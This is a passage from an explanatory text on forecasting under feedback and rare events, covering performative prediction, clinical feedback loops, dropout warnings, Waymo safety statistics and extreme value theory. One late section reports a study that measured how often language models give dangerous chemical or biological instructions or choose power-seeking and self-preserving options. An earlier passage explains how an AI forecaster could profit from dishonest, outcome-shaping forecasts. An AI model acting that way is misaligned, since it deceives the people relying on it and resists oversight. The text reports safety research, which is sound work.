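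The inequality holds because the setting always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. If it drops below zero, the range becomes infinite and contains every outcome, and if it exceeds one, the range is empty and contains none. For $\gamma = 0.02$, the bound is 5.1 percentage points after 1,000 outcomes and 0.5 after 10,000, for any data.

A forecaster can achieve this coverage, like calibration, without knowing anything about the subject. For example, giving infinite ranges nine times out of ten and empty ones the rest of the time would produce 90% coverage. It is therefore more useful to measure how wide the ranges are and how soon coverage recovers after a shift. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) describes a method that speeds up recovery by recalculating past errors with the current model. In a simulation with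 an abrupt shift and a 90% target, the method's ranges had 90.5% coverage and an average width of 2.9. Four versions without this adjustment had coverage of 91% to 96% and average widths of 3.9 to 6.3.

A larger step size makes the method react faster but also makes the ranges less stable. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) presents a method that adapts to the size of the shift, so the user doesn't have to know it beforehand. All these methods learn from a steady supply of outcomes. That suits a forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand, but for a forecast of five-year survival, the first correction would come five years after the forecast.

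## Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also change the conditions. Suppose an agency publishes a probability $p$ that a bank will fail within a year. Depositors withdraw more money when $p$ is higher, so the bank's chance of failure becomes $0.1 + 0.8p$. If the agency says 10%, the chance is 18%. If it then raises its forecast to 18%, the chance rises to 24.4%. Only a forecast of 50% matches the resulting chance, because $0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.5$.

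An agency that gave 1,000 such banks a 50% chance of failing would be perfectly calibrated, since 500 of them would fail. If it gave them a 0% chance, only 100 would fail. The 50% forecast is self-fulfilling, meaning that it makes the predicted event more likely. A self-defeating forecast makes the event less likely, as when a warning of a traffic jam sends drivers down another road.

### Can a public forecast be right?

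The sociologist Robert Merton made the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" famous in 1948 with a story in which a rumour of insolvency ruins a sound bank. Economists had worried about self-defeating forecasts even earlier. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this problem makes accurate economic forecasts generally impossible, according to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025).

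Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) argued in *The Predictability of Social Events* that a public forecast can be correct even if people react to it. For a single probability, let $g(p)$ be the chance of the event once people have heard the forecast $p$. Since $g(p)$ lies between 0 and 1, the difference $g(p)-p$ is zero or more at $p=0$ and zero or less at $p=1$. If $g$ has no jumps, the difference must be zero for some $p$, so that forecast matches the event's actual chance.

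The argument doesn't show how to find that forecast, and it fails if $g$ has jumps. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data. Jumps are common when institutions act on a cut-off. If a school tutors every pupil whose forecast falls below a cut-off, pupils' chances change abruptly there.

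Perdomo gives an example in which the true chance is one point above any forecast up to 50% and one point below any higher forecast, so no single forecast can be correct. But if the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 50% and slightly over 50%, the event will happen 51% of the time after the first forecast and about 49% after the second, so the forecasts are correct on average. Randomising also makes calibration possible against an adversary who controls the weather, and Perdomo proves that such methods work however forecasts affect outcomes. The forecaster doesn't need to know $g$ and needs about as much data as in ordinary learning.

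The resulting forecasts may still be poor. In the same example, the coin-tossing forecaster has a Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who always says 0% has a score of 0.01, because the event then happens only 1% of the time.

The economist Robert Lucas raised a related problem in 1976, now called the Lucas critique. Relationships in past data may depend on the policy in force at the time, so they aren't a reliable guide to what a new policy will do. Suppose firms hire more people when prices rise unexpectedly, so employment has been high in years of high inflation. If a government raises inflation permanently to create jobs, firms will come to expect the higher inflation and the relationship will disappear, so the policy itself will have caused a concept shift.

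### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave the problem its modern form in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Let $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ be the distribution of cases that results when people act on a model with parameters $\theta$, and let $\ell$ be the loss. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the cases that its own use produces:

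$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\big[\ell(Z;\theta)\big].$$

An optimal model has the lowest performative risk. A stable model only has to be the best model for the data that its own use produces, so retraining on those data leaves it unchanged. In the bank example, the two are very different:

| Published forecast | Banks that fail | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
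| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 10% | 18% | 0.154 |
| 50% (stable) | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

A 50% forecast is stable because, when half the banks fail, no other constant forecast scores better on those banks. But the expected score for a forecast of $p$ is $0.1 + 0.6p - 0.6p^2$, which is worst at 50%.

The two optimal forecasts are 0% and 100%. They have the same Brier score, although nine times as many banks fail after a forecast of 100%. An agency that cares about bank failures must therefore include them in the loss function.

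Both optimal forecasts are also dishonest. An agency that publishes 0%, for example, knows that the risk is 10%. The proof that the Brier score rewards honesty assumed that the forecast does not affect the true probability. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson study this problem for an AI forecaster that can influence the world. One remedy is to train the forecaster as if the probability of the event did not depend on its forecast. In the bank example, this training removes the reward for dishonesty but leads to the harmful forecast of 50%.

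Repeated retraining, in which the developer refits the model each time to the newest data, can lead to the same place. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data move when the model's parameters change by one unit, $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes. For a single probability scored by squared error, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are equal, so $\varepsilon$ must be below 1. For the bank, $\varepsilon$ is 0.8, and each retraining moves the forecast a fifth of the remaining distance to 50%. If a forecast of $p$ made the chance of a traffic jam $1-p$, then $\varepsilon$ would be 1 and the forecast could alternate between 10% and 90% forever as the model is retrained, even though a forecast of 50% would match the actual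 chance.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the model with the *highest* performative risk when $\varepsilon$ is between $\gamma/(2\beta)$ and $\gamma/\beta$. The bank's 0.8 is in that range. However, Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models are close together when $\varepsilon$ is small.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves convergence to a stable model for any learning method whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. The survey *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes finding a stable point as the first algorithmic goal in managing predictions that change outcomes. For the bank, reaching a stable point means 500 failures per 1,000.

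### Why records mislead after a decision

In hospitals, forecasts usually affect outcomes through treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) discusses a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Suppose the model gives 100 patients a 60% risk, and prompt treatment halves that risk. Only 30 patients develop low blood pressure, so the model seems to have overestimated the risk. Retraining it on these records would lower the forecast for similar patients to 30%. If doctors treat only patients with a forecast above 50%, they will stop treating such patients, and 60 in every 100 will develop low blood pressure.

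A decision to withhold treatment can instead make a prediction of death come true. In another illustration from Balcarcel and colleagues, a hospital refuses ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to anyone with a predicted survival below 10%. The model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital refuses ECMO to such patients, they die, and the retrained model predicts a 0% chance for the next one. If ECMO improves in the meantime, nobody finds out that it could now save them.

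Sometimes the decision based on a forecast prevents anyone from observing the outcome it predicted. A lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, and a court never learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. The missing outcomes are mostly those of people with unfavorable forecasts, so a model's accuracy among accepted applicants is weak evidence of its accuracy among refused ones.

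*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced and using records of patients who received treatment despite a poor forecast. These patients may be unusual, though, because a doctor who ignored the forecast probably had a reason.

### Accurate models that harm patients

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a model can harm patients even as it gets better at ranking them by their chance of survival. In their example, a hospital that has given radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer decides to spare some of them the side effects by treating only those with a good chance of surviving six months. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so they lose the treatment, even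 though fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 60% of the slow-tumour patients and 40% of the fast-tumour patients survive. Without it, survival stays at 60% for slow tumours but falls to 20% for fast ones. The table compares this case with one in which a model directs a drug to 100 people with a 40% risk of a heart attack, but not to 100 others with a 10% risk. The drug halves the risk.

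| Use of the model | Bad outcomes before | Bad outcomes after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding radiotherapy from patients with fast tumours | 100 deaths | 120 deaths | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Giving the drug to high-risk people | 50 heart attacks | 30 heart attacks | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The harmful policy widens the gap between the two groups, which makes them easier to rank, and the helpful policy narrows it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found in simulations that harmful policies sometimes raised the AUROC by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects. They suggest that a successful intervention could also help explain low scores such as those in the 2021 study of Epic's sepsis model. Confirming this would require evidence that the alerts led to better treatment, which a low AUROC can't provide.

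Calibration shows a change in both cases. The first model forecast 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% survived. The second forecast a 40% risk of a heart attack, but only 20% of patients had one. However, an unrelated shift in the patients could produce the same gaps.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after it is introduced, then for every group either the treatment stayed the same or the change in treatment did not affect the outcome. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. That conclusion is too strong because it considers only the predicted outcome. If the hospital had stopped giving radiotherapy to patients with *slow* tumours, survival and calibration would have stayed the same, and those patients would have avoided the side effects.

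The theorems cover a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. They show that harm can go unnoticed but don't establish how often this happens.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin gave schools a yearly forecast of each middle-school pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. A "high risk" label was meant to prompt help that would keep the pupil in school and so make the forecast wrong. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) uses nearly a decade of records to test whether the labels had this effect.

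The forecasts ranked pupils well. About 97% of those labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 70% of those labelled high risk. But the predicted chances of graduating were too low, especially for White pupils. White pupils given about a 35% chance graduated at the same 80% rate as non-White pupils given about a 60% chance. A school that helped pupils in order of their predicted chances, lowest first, would therefore have put White pupils ahead of others with the same real risk.

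Perdomo and colleagues estimated the label's effect with a regression discontinuity design. The system labelled pupils high risk if their score plus a margin of about 0.03 was below 0.785. Pupils just above and just below this cut-off are nearly alike except for the label, so a jump in graduation rates at the cut-off estimates the label's effect.

| Change of label | Pupils compared | Effect on graduation | 95% interval |
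|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |

The high-risk label may have helped pupils a lot or not at all. The estimate applies only to pupils near the cutoff and provides little evidence about those with much lower scores. It measures the label's total effect, including any discouragement it caused. One former pupil told The Markup, a news site that investigated the system in 2023, that calling children high risk meant "you're not even giving them a chance".

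Randomised trials of similar systems elsewhere also found little effect. In one, with 73 schools and about 38,000 pupils, chronic absence fell slightly after a year, but suspensions and low grades did not change. One reason may be that a warning has no effect unless a school acts on it. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), Wisconsin neither told schools what to do with the scores nor systematically recorded what they did.

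Perdomo and colleagues also question whether schools needed individual forecasts. A model that used only facts about schools and districts picked out an equally large group of pupils whose graduation rate was also below 70%. If help raises each pupil's chances of graduating by 5 percentage points, helping either group would produce about 360 extra graduates, since each group contains 11% of the roughly 65,000 pupils in a school year. This assumes that help works equally well for everyone who is not already very likely to graduate.

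### AI forecasts in prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a forecast. AI models now trade in these markets, so their forecasts can move the prices that other forecasters use. *Prediction Arena* (2026) tests models by letting them trade with real money on live markets.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that ten language-model agents provide only about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters. It attributes this to training that fits models to human preferences, which makes the agents' errors similar. By the standard formula for equally correlated errors, 1.4 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.68, and even an unlimited number of such agents would provide only about as much information as 1.5 independent forecasters. If these agents did much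 of the trading, their shared errors would affect the price instead of cancelling out.

Models can also use a prediction market's price to make their forecasts. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) studied markets on which words companies will use in calls with investors, and found that language models were better calibrated when they treated the market's probability as a baseline to evaluate. If models then trade on their forecasts, their trades can repeat an error in the price and appear to confirm it. The study used past prices and did not examine this feedback. A change in the price also does not necessarily change the event being forecast.

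### Testing whether a forecast has an effect

Many forecasts barely affect their targets. Balcarcel and colleagues use weather as their example, since predicting rain doesn't make it rain. Entrants in the contests on Dutch births and American teenagers predicted outcomes that had already happened, so their forecasts could not change them. Even when a forecast does affect the outcome, the effect may be too small to matter. If the bank's chance of failure were $0.1 + 0.01p$, a forecast of $p = 10\%$ would lead to failure 10.1% of the time.

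A randomised experiment can measure a forecast's influence on the outcome. Suppose the agency in the original example published 10% for some banks and 20% for others, chosen at random. If the failure rates were then 18% and 26%, the agency would need about 420 banks in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. With the weaker influence, it would need about 1.4 million, but an effect that small would hardly matter.

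For medical models, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend cluster-randomised trials, which randomly select the doctors or hospitals that get the model. These trials compare patients' outcomes, not the accuracy of the forecasts. Balcarcel and colleagues agree that such trials are the gold standard but warn that they can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

An institution can also keep a holdout, a small random share of cases in which nobody acts on the forecast. A lender could approve a random 1% of the applicants it would normally refuse and see how many repay. The lender bears the cost of the extra defaults, but a hospital that ignored some of its warnings of septic shock would put patients at risk.

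Without randomisation, analysts can look in the records for signs that predictions influenced outcomes. Perdomo and colleagues checked whether Wisconsin's scores helped predict graduation once a model had all the pupils' other data. The scores were derived from those data, so any extra predictive power would suggest that schools had acted on the scores. The result was inconclusive. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) addresses the similar problem of detecting a model's influence in a continuing stream of data.

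### Forecasts conditional on an action

Many of these problems arise because one number has to describe a future that depends on a decision. A forecast conditional on an action, which Balcarcel and colleagues call prediction under intervention, gives a separate number for each option:

| Tumour | Survival with radiotherapy | Survival without it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 60% | 60% |
| Fast | 40% | 20% |

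The hospital can now see that radiotherapy helps only patients with fast tumours. Changing who gets the treatment doesn't make these numbers wrong, as long as the treatment and the patient population stay the same.

Survival with and without radiotherapy is harder to estimate than an ordinary forecast. The best source is a randomised trial with detailed information about each patient. Ordinary records can mislead if doctors gave radiotherapy mainly to fitter patients, who would have lived longer anyway. Analysts can adjust for fitness if the records include it, but not if only the doctors knew it. A hospital that has always given everyone radiotherapy has no records of what happens without it, so it can't learn from its own files that survival with a fast tumour would fall to 20%.

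## Why rare events are hard to learn and hard to test

A hospital that has always given radiotherapy has no record of what happens without it. Anyone who forecasts rare events is short of records too, and how short depends on the kind of event:

- Some events are rare but repeated. Almost no mile of driving ends in a death, yet 32,719 people died on American roads in 2013, so analysts can count such deaths and study their causes.
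- Some events have never happened, although their ingredients have. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, call plausible extremes that nobody has yet observed gray swans. An example is a storm that follows a known hurricane track but is stronger than any storm seen there.
- Some events are of a kind that nobody had listed before they happened. These are black swans.

Analysts can estimate the rate of repeated events by counting them. For gray swans, they have to extrapolate or simulate, and for black swans they can at best estimate how often surprises of any kind occur.

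### The rule of three

Suppose a company tests a medical chatbot on 10,000 questions and finds no dangerous answers. If each answer independently has a probability $p$ of being dangerous, the chance of a clean result in $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} = \frac{2.996}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

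The approximation uses the fact that $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three.

If the chatbot gives no dangerous answers to 10,000 test questions, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. That result is consistent with as many as 300 dangerous answers if people then ask it a million questions. A chatbot with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would pass the test 37% of the time and then give about 100 dangerous answers per million questions. To lower the bound to one failure per million questions, the company would need three million tests without a failure. A single failure in $n$ tests raises the bound from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$.

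The rule also assumes that the test questions are like the ones people will ask and that the trials are independent, so asking 100 questions 100 times each is not the same as testing the chatbot on 10,000 different questions.

### How far a driverless car must drive

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked whether test drives could show that driverless cars are safe. American road crashes killed 32,719 people in 2013 over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher than this.

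A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of passing that test. A fleet with half the human death rate would pass 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of the human rate would pass 74% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a death rate only 20% below the human one, a fleet would need to drive more than 10 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need other ways of testing safety.

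Driverless taxis have now covered almost the distance in the first calculation. In September 2026 Waymo, which runs by far the largest American fleet, published results for its driverless miles up to the end of June. Waymo compares its 271.3 million miles with the record of human drivers in the same parts of the same five cities:

| Crashes, whoever was at fault | Difference from human drivers | Crashes avoided |
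|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | −95% | 55 |
| Any reported injury | −82% | 841 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | −82% | 357 |

The first row implies about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. At the national rate, human drivers would have had only about three deaths over the same distance, so even zero deaths would barely have been significant.

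*Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (Metzger, 2026) reports three fatal collisions involving a Waymo, none judged to be the Waymo's fault. If all three fell within the 271.3 million miles and killed one person each, the rate would be 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 3.2, or from about a fifth of the national rate to three times it.

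The national rate is also a poor benchmark for city taxis. It includes freeways and country roads. It also counts each death once, even if two cars were involved, whereas Waymo's record includes every fatal collision its cars were part of.

Analysts also cannot assume that deaths have fallen as much as serious injuries. Waymo counts fatal crashes as serious crashes, so any fatal crashes in these data are among the three serious ones.

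Independent research supports the results on less severe crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, studied about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The first figure is based on 64 crashes and varies between cities, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they do not publish their driverless mileage.

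Pooled miles may not meet the assumptions behind the rule of three. Waymo's total combines many versions of its software, and an update could introduce a fault that earlier miles could not have revealed. Cars with the same software can also fail together. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes an apparent shutdown of the Chinese service Apollo Go in April 2026. Its taxis stopped all over Wuhan, some on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. A million uneventful trips by one fleet are therefore weaker evidence about such faults than a million independent trials would be.

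### Why most alarms are false

Rare events also make warnings unreliable. Take an event that occurs in 1 of every 10,000 cases and a detector with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity, which means that it flags 99% of events and clears 99% of non-events. In a million cases, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No event | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

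Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are correct, or about 1%. An alarm multiplies the odds of the event by 99, but those odds started at 1 to 9,999.

Catching the one missed event would hardly change the share of alarms that are correct. Specificity would have to rise to 99.99% for half of the alarms to be correct. A second detector of the same quality, applied only to the flagged cases, would have nearly the same effect if its mistakes were independent of the first's, leaving 98 correct alarms and 100 false ones. If both detectors react to the same misleading features, most of the false alarms will remain.

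AUROC ignores the base rate, so a detector for a rare event can have an AUROC of 0.99 even when almost all its alarms are false.

Whether a 1% success rate is too low depends on how much effort or harm the response involves. In Seldin's example, calling out the fire brigade was worthwhile at a risk of 1 in 1,500. But an alarm that leads to an arrest or an operation should be far more likely to be correct. Staff who have seen 99 false alarms may also ignore the next one.

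### Why average scores miss rare events

A forecaster who says that an event will never happen can have an almost perfect Brier score. If the event's true rate is 1 in 1,000, always forecasting zero costs only $(0-0.001)^2 = 0.000001$ more, on average, than forecasting the true rate. The logarithmic score treats the two forecasts very differently:

| Forecast for every case | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
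|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001000 | infinite |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001000 | 0.0138 |
| 1 in 1,000 (true rate) | 0.000999 | 0.0079 |
| 1 in 500 | 0.001000 | 0.0082 |

If an event has a true probability of 0.001, forecasts of 0 and 0.002 get the same expected Brier score, because both are off by 0.001. If the event is a flood, a city that relied on the first forecast would build no defences, while one that relied on the second would only build too many.

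No scoring rule can make up for a test set that contains no events. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of zero probability, but only if the event happens. If an event has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in each case, there is a 37% chance that it never happens in 1,000 independent cases, and a forecaster who always says zero then gets a perfect score.

The number of cases needed to compare two rates $p_0$ and $p_1$ is approximately

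$$n = \frac{\left(1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_0)^2}.$$

The constants correspond to a one-sided test with a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Telling a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 500 takes about 8,000 cases, whereas telling 10% from 20% takes only about 70. Both tests have to distinguish roughly 7 or 8 events from twice as many, but collecting that many events takes far more cases when the rate is low.

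### Reweighting the rare class

Class imbalance, in which one outcome greatly outnumbers the other, also affects training. If 100 of a bank's 100,000 recorded card payments were fraudulent, a model could reach 99.9% accuracy by never predicting fraud. Common remedies are to count each fraudulent payment many times or to discard most of the legitimate ones.

If the bank counts each fraud 999 times, fraudulent and legitimate payments have equal total weight. The model then learns as if half of all payments were fraudulent, so its probabilities are far too high. The weighting multiplies the odds of fraud by 999, so the bank can correct the forecasts by dividing the odds by 999. A forecast of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, becomes about 0.9%. This is the same correction as for a label shift, and it works only if the model was well calibrated on the weighted data.

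Reweighting may not be necessary. If a model has learned the exact probabilities, counting each fraud 999 times and flagging payments with a predicted fraud probability above 50% selects the same payments as leaving the data unweighted and flagging those above 0.1%. As with covariate shift, weights matter more when the model is too simple to fit every case.

Weighting the fraud cases more heavily doesn't add information. The bank still has only 100 examples of fraud, and a flexible model may overfit them because each now counts 999 times. Weighting also assumes that future frauds will look like those 100.

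### Good–Turing estimates of the unseen

If $N_1$ kinds of case have each appeared exactly once in $n$ cases, the chance that the next case is of a new kind is about $N_1/n$. The statistician I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing.

To see why, let kind $k$ have probability $p_k$. It appears exactly once in $n$ independent cases with probability $np_k(1-p_k)^{n-1}$. Adding up over all kinds and dividing by $n$ gives

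$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[N_1]}{n} = \sum_k p_k(1-p_k)^{n-1}.$$

Each term on the right is the chance that kind $k$ is absent from $n-1$ cases and then appears in the next one. The sum is therefore the chance that the next case after $n-1$ is of a new kind, which is nearly the same as the chance after $n$.

Driverless cars provide an example. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 involving a driverless Waymo in which someone was hurt or an airbag deployed. Most were of familiar kinds, and in 48 another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. But about eight seem to be unique. In one, a driver seems to have rammed a stopped Waymo on purpose. In another, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes.

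The strangest crash began when a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it was not qualified to use. The car stopped in the right-hand lane, an SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, and the truck fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

With eight such crashes, the estimated chance that the next serious crash will be of a new kind is 8/78, or about 10%. The estimate is rough, partly because it depends on how finely crashes are divided into kinds. If "unusual behaviour by a person" counts as one kind, several of the eight are no longer unique.

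The estimate also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones, so it doesn't cover surprises that arise because Waymo moves to a snowy city or changes its software. It shows only how often to expect something new, which is little help in judging how much harm the new thing will do.

### Extreme value theory

When the event is an extreme value of something measurable, such as temperature, analysts can extrapolate from the largest values on record. Extreme value theory shows that, for a wide range of distributions, the amount $y$ by which a quantity $X$ exceeds a high threshold $u$ follows approximately one family of curves:

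$$P(X > u+y \mid X > u) \approx \left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the scale of the excesses and $\xi$ sets the shape of the tail. At $\xi = 0$ the formula becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$. A negative $\xi$ means the quantity has a maximum, and a positive $\xi$ means very large values are much more common than at $\xi = 0$.

Small changes in $\xi$ matter a great deal. Suppose the temperature in a town passes a threshold about once every ten years, and $\sigma$ is 1 °C. The heat that the town should expect once in 1,000 years is then:

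| Shape $\xi$ | Once-in-1,000-years heat, above the threshold | Maximum possible |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 3.0 °C | 5 °C |
| 0 | 4.6 °C | none |
| 0.2 | 7.6 °C | none |

A century of records would contain about ten days or spells above the threshold. With ten values, the standard error of $\xi$ is about 0.3, which is too large to distinguish these three tails.

The method also assumes that whatever produced the moderate extremes will produce the record ones. If ordinary hot spells come from sunny weather but the worst come from sunny weather over dry soil, the moderate cases may be a poor guide to the worst. A warming climate also breaks the assumption, because the distribution of temperatures is shifting.

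### Forecasting rare AI behaviour

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applied extreme value theory to the chatbot company's problem. Developers typically test a language model on hundreds or thousands of queries before it receives billions in use. A plain test records only whether each answer was bad. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Anthropic, measured the probability that a given query produces the bad behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. This is more informative because a query that the model nearly always refuses can still have an elicitation probability of one in a million.

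The forecast takes four steps:

1. Draw a sample of test queries and estimate the elicitation probability $p$ of each.
2. Convert each probability into a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises as $p$ rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates the score to the logarithm of how rare such a high score is.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use.

The line means that $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the elicitation probability of the worst query, shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose that probability is 1 in 1,000,000 for the worst of 100 queries and 1 in 10,000 for the worst of 1,000. The logarithm has shrunk by a third. If the pattern continues, the probability will be about 1 in 460 for the worst of 10,000 queries and about 1 in 60 for the worst of 100,000. A test that sampled one answer to each of 1,000 queries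 would almost certainly have found nothing.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance and used samples of 100 to 1,000 to forecast the value for the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the team forecast from 900 queries to 90,000.

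The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so if 72% of forecasts were off by no more than one, the rest were off by at least 3.5 on average, a factor of about 3,000. The line depends on only ten queries, so it is sensitive to which ones are sampled. Still, the method underestimated the risk only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates.

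Even when each query is very unlikely to cause harm, the risk adds up over many queries. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance of at least one. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk too, using 1,000 test queries. Their average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the bell curve.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which takes little computation. In a smaller experiment, the team sampled full answers and searched them for a keyword that would make them useful to an attacker. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

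The team also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving options in multiple-choice questions under different developer instructions. The forecast probabilities were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. The gap was smaller in the cases that matter most, where no test instruction had made the bad option the more likely choice. There the average error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the bell curve.

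All the forecasts assume that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as the test queries. Attackers who adapt to a model's refusals violate that assumption, and Jones and colleagues did not test that case. They also checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, whereas going from a thousand queries to a billion means extending the line over six.

### Making rare events common in a simulator

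If a simulator can reproduce the process behind a rare event, analysts can make the event more common in the simulation and then weight the results to correct for this. This method, importance sampling, uses the same kind of weights as the correction for covariate shift. A case that the simulation made 100 times more common gets a weight of one hundredth.

One version copies the runs that move closer to the rare event and drops the others. Suppose a disaster requires four steps in a row, each with a 10% chance, for an overall probability of 1 in 10,000. An analyst starts 1,000 runs, and about 100 get past the first step. The analyst makes ten copies of each of these, continues each copy with different random draws, and repeats the procedure after the second and third steps. About 100 runs end in disaster. Each counts as a thousandth of an original run, because the analyst copied tenfold three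 times, so the estimate is $100/1{,}000/1{,}000$, or 1 in 10,000. Simulating 100 disasters directly would have taken about a million runs.

It is hard to tell which runs are promising. Current heat is a good sign of a seasonal heat wave, but a one-week heat wave can develop from a pattern of air pressure before temperatures rise. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) used a learned weather model to pick the promising runs. They trained it on 100 simulated years from PlaSim, a fairly simple physics-based climate model. They then started 400 PlaSim runs in early July. At regular intervals, they used the learned model to predict each run's temperature in early August and copied the runs with forecasts of extreme heat.

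PlaSim is cheap enough that the team could also run it 50,000 times without any guidance, which gave them the right answer to compare against. The results for one-week heat waves over France and the American Midwest were:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| 400 guided PlaSim runs | Accurate for events as rare as once in 50,000 years |
| 400 unguided PlaSim runs | Accurate up to about once in 50 years |
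| 400 runs guided by current heat | Wrongly suggested a maximum intensity beyond about once in 100 years |
| 50,000 runs of the learned model alone | Biased even for events expected every few decades |
| Extreme value theory, 400 PlaSim runs | Right answer within the uncertainty range, but the range was up to four times wider |

The learned model therefore simulated extremes poorly but predicted well where PlaSim would produce them. For events expected once in 10,000 years, runs guided by the model produced examples more than 100 times as efficiently as unguided runs. The gain in the precision of the estimated probability was smaller over France, peaking at a factor of 25 and falling to 10 for the rarest events.

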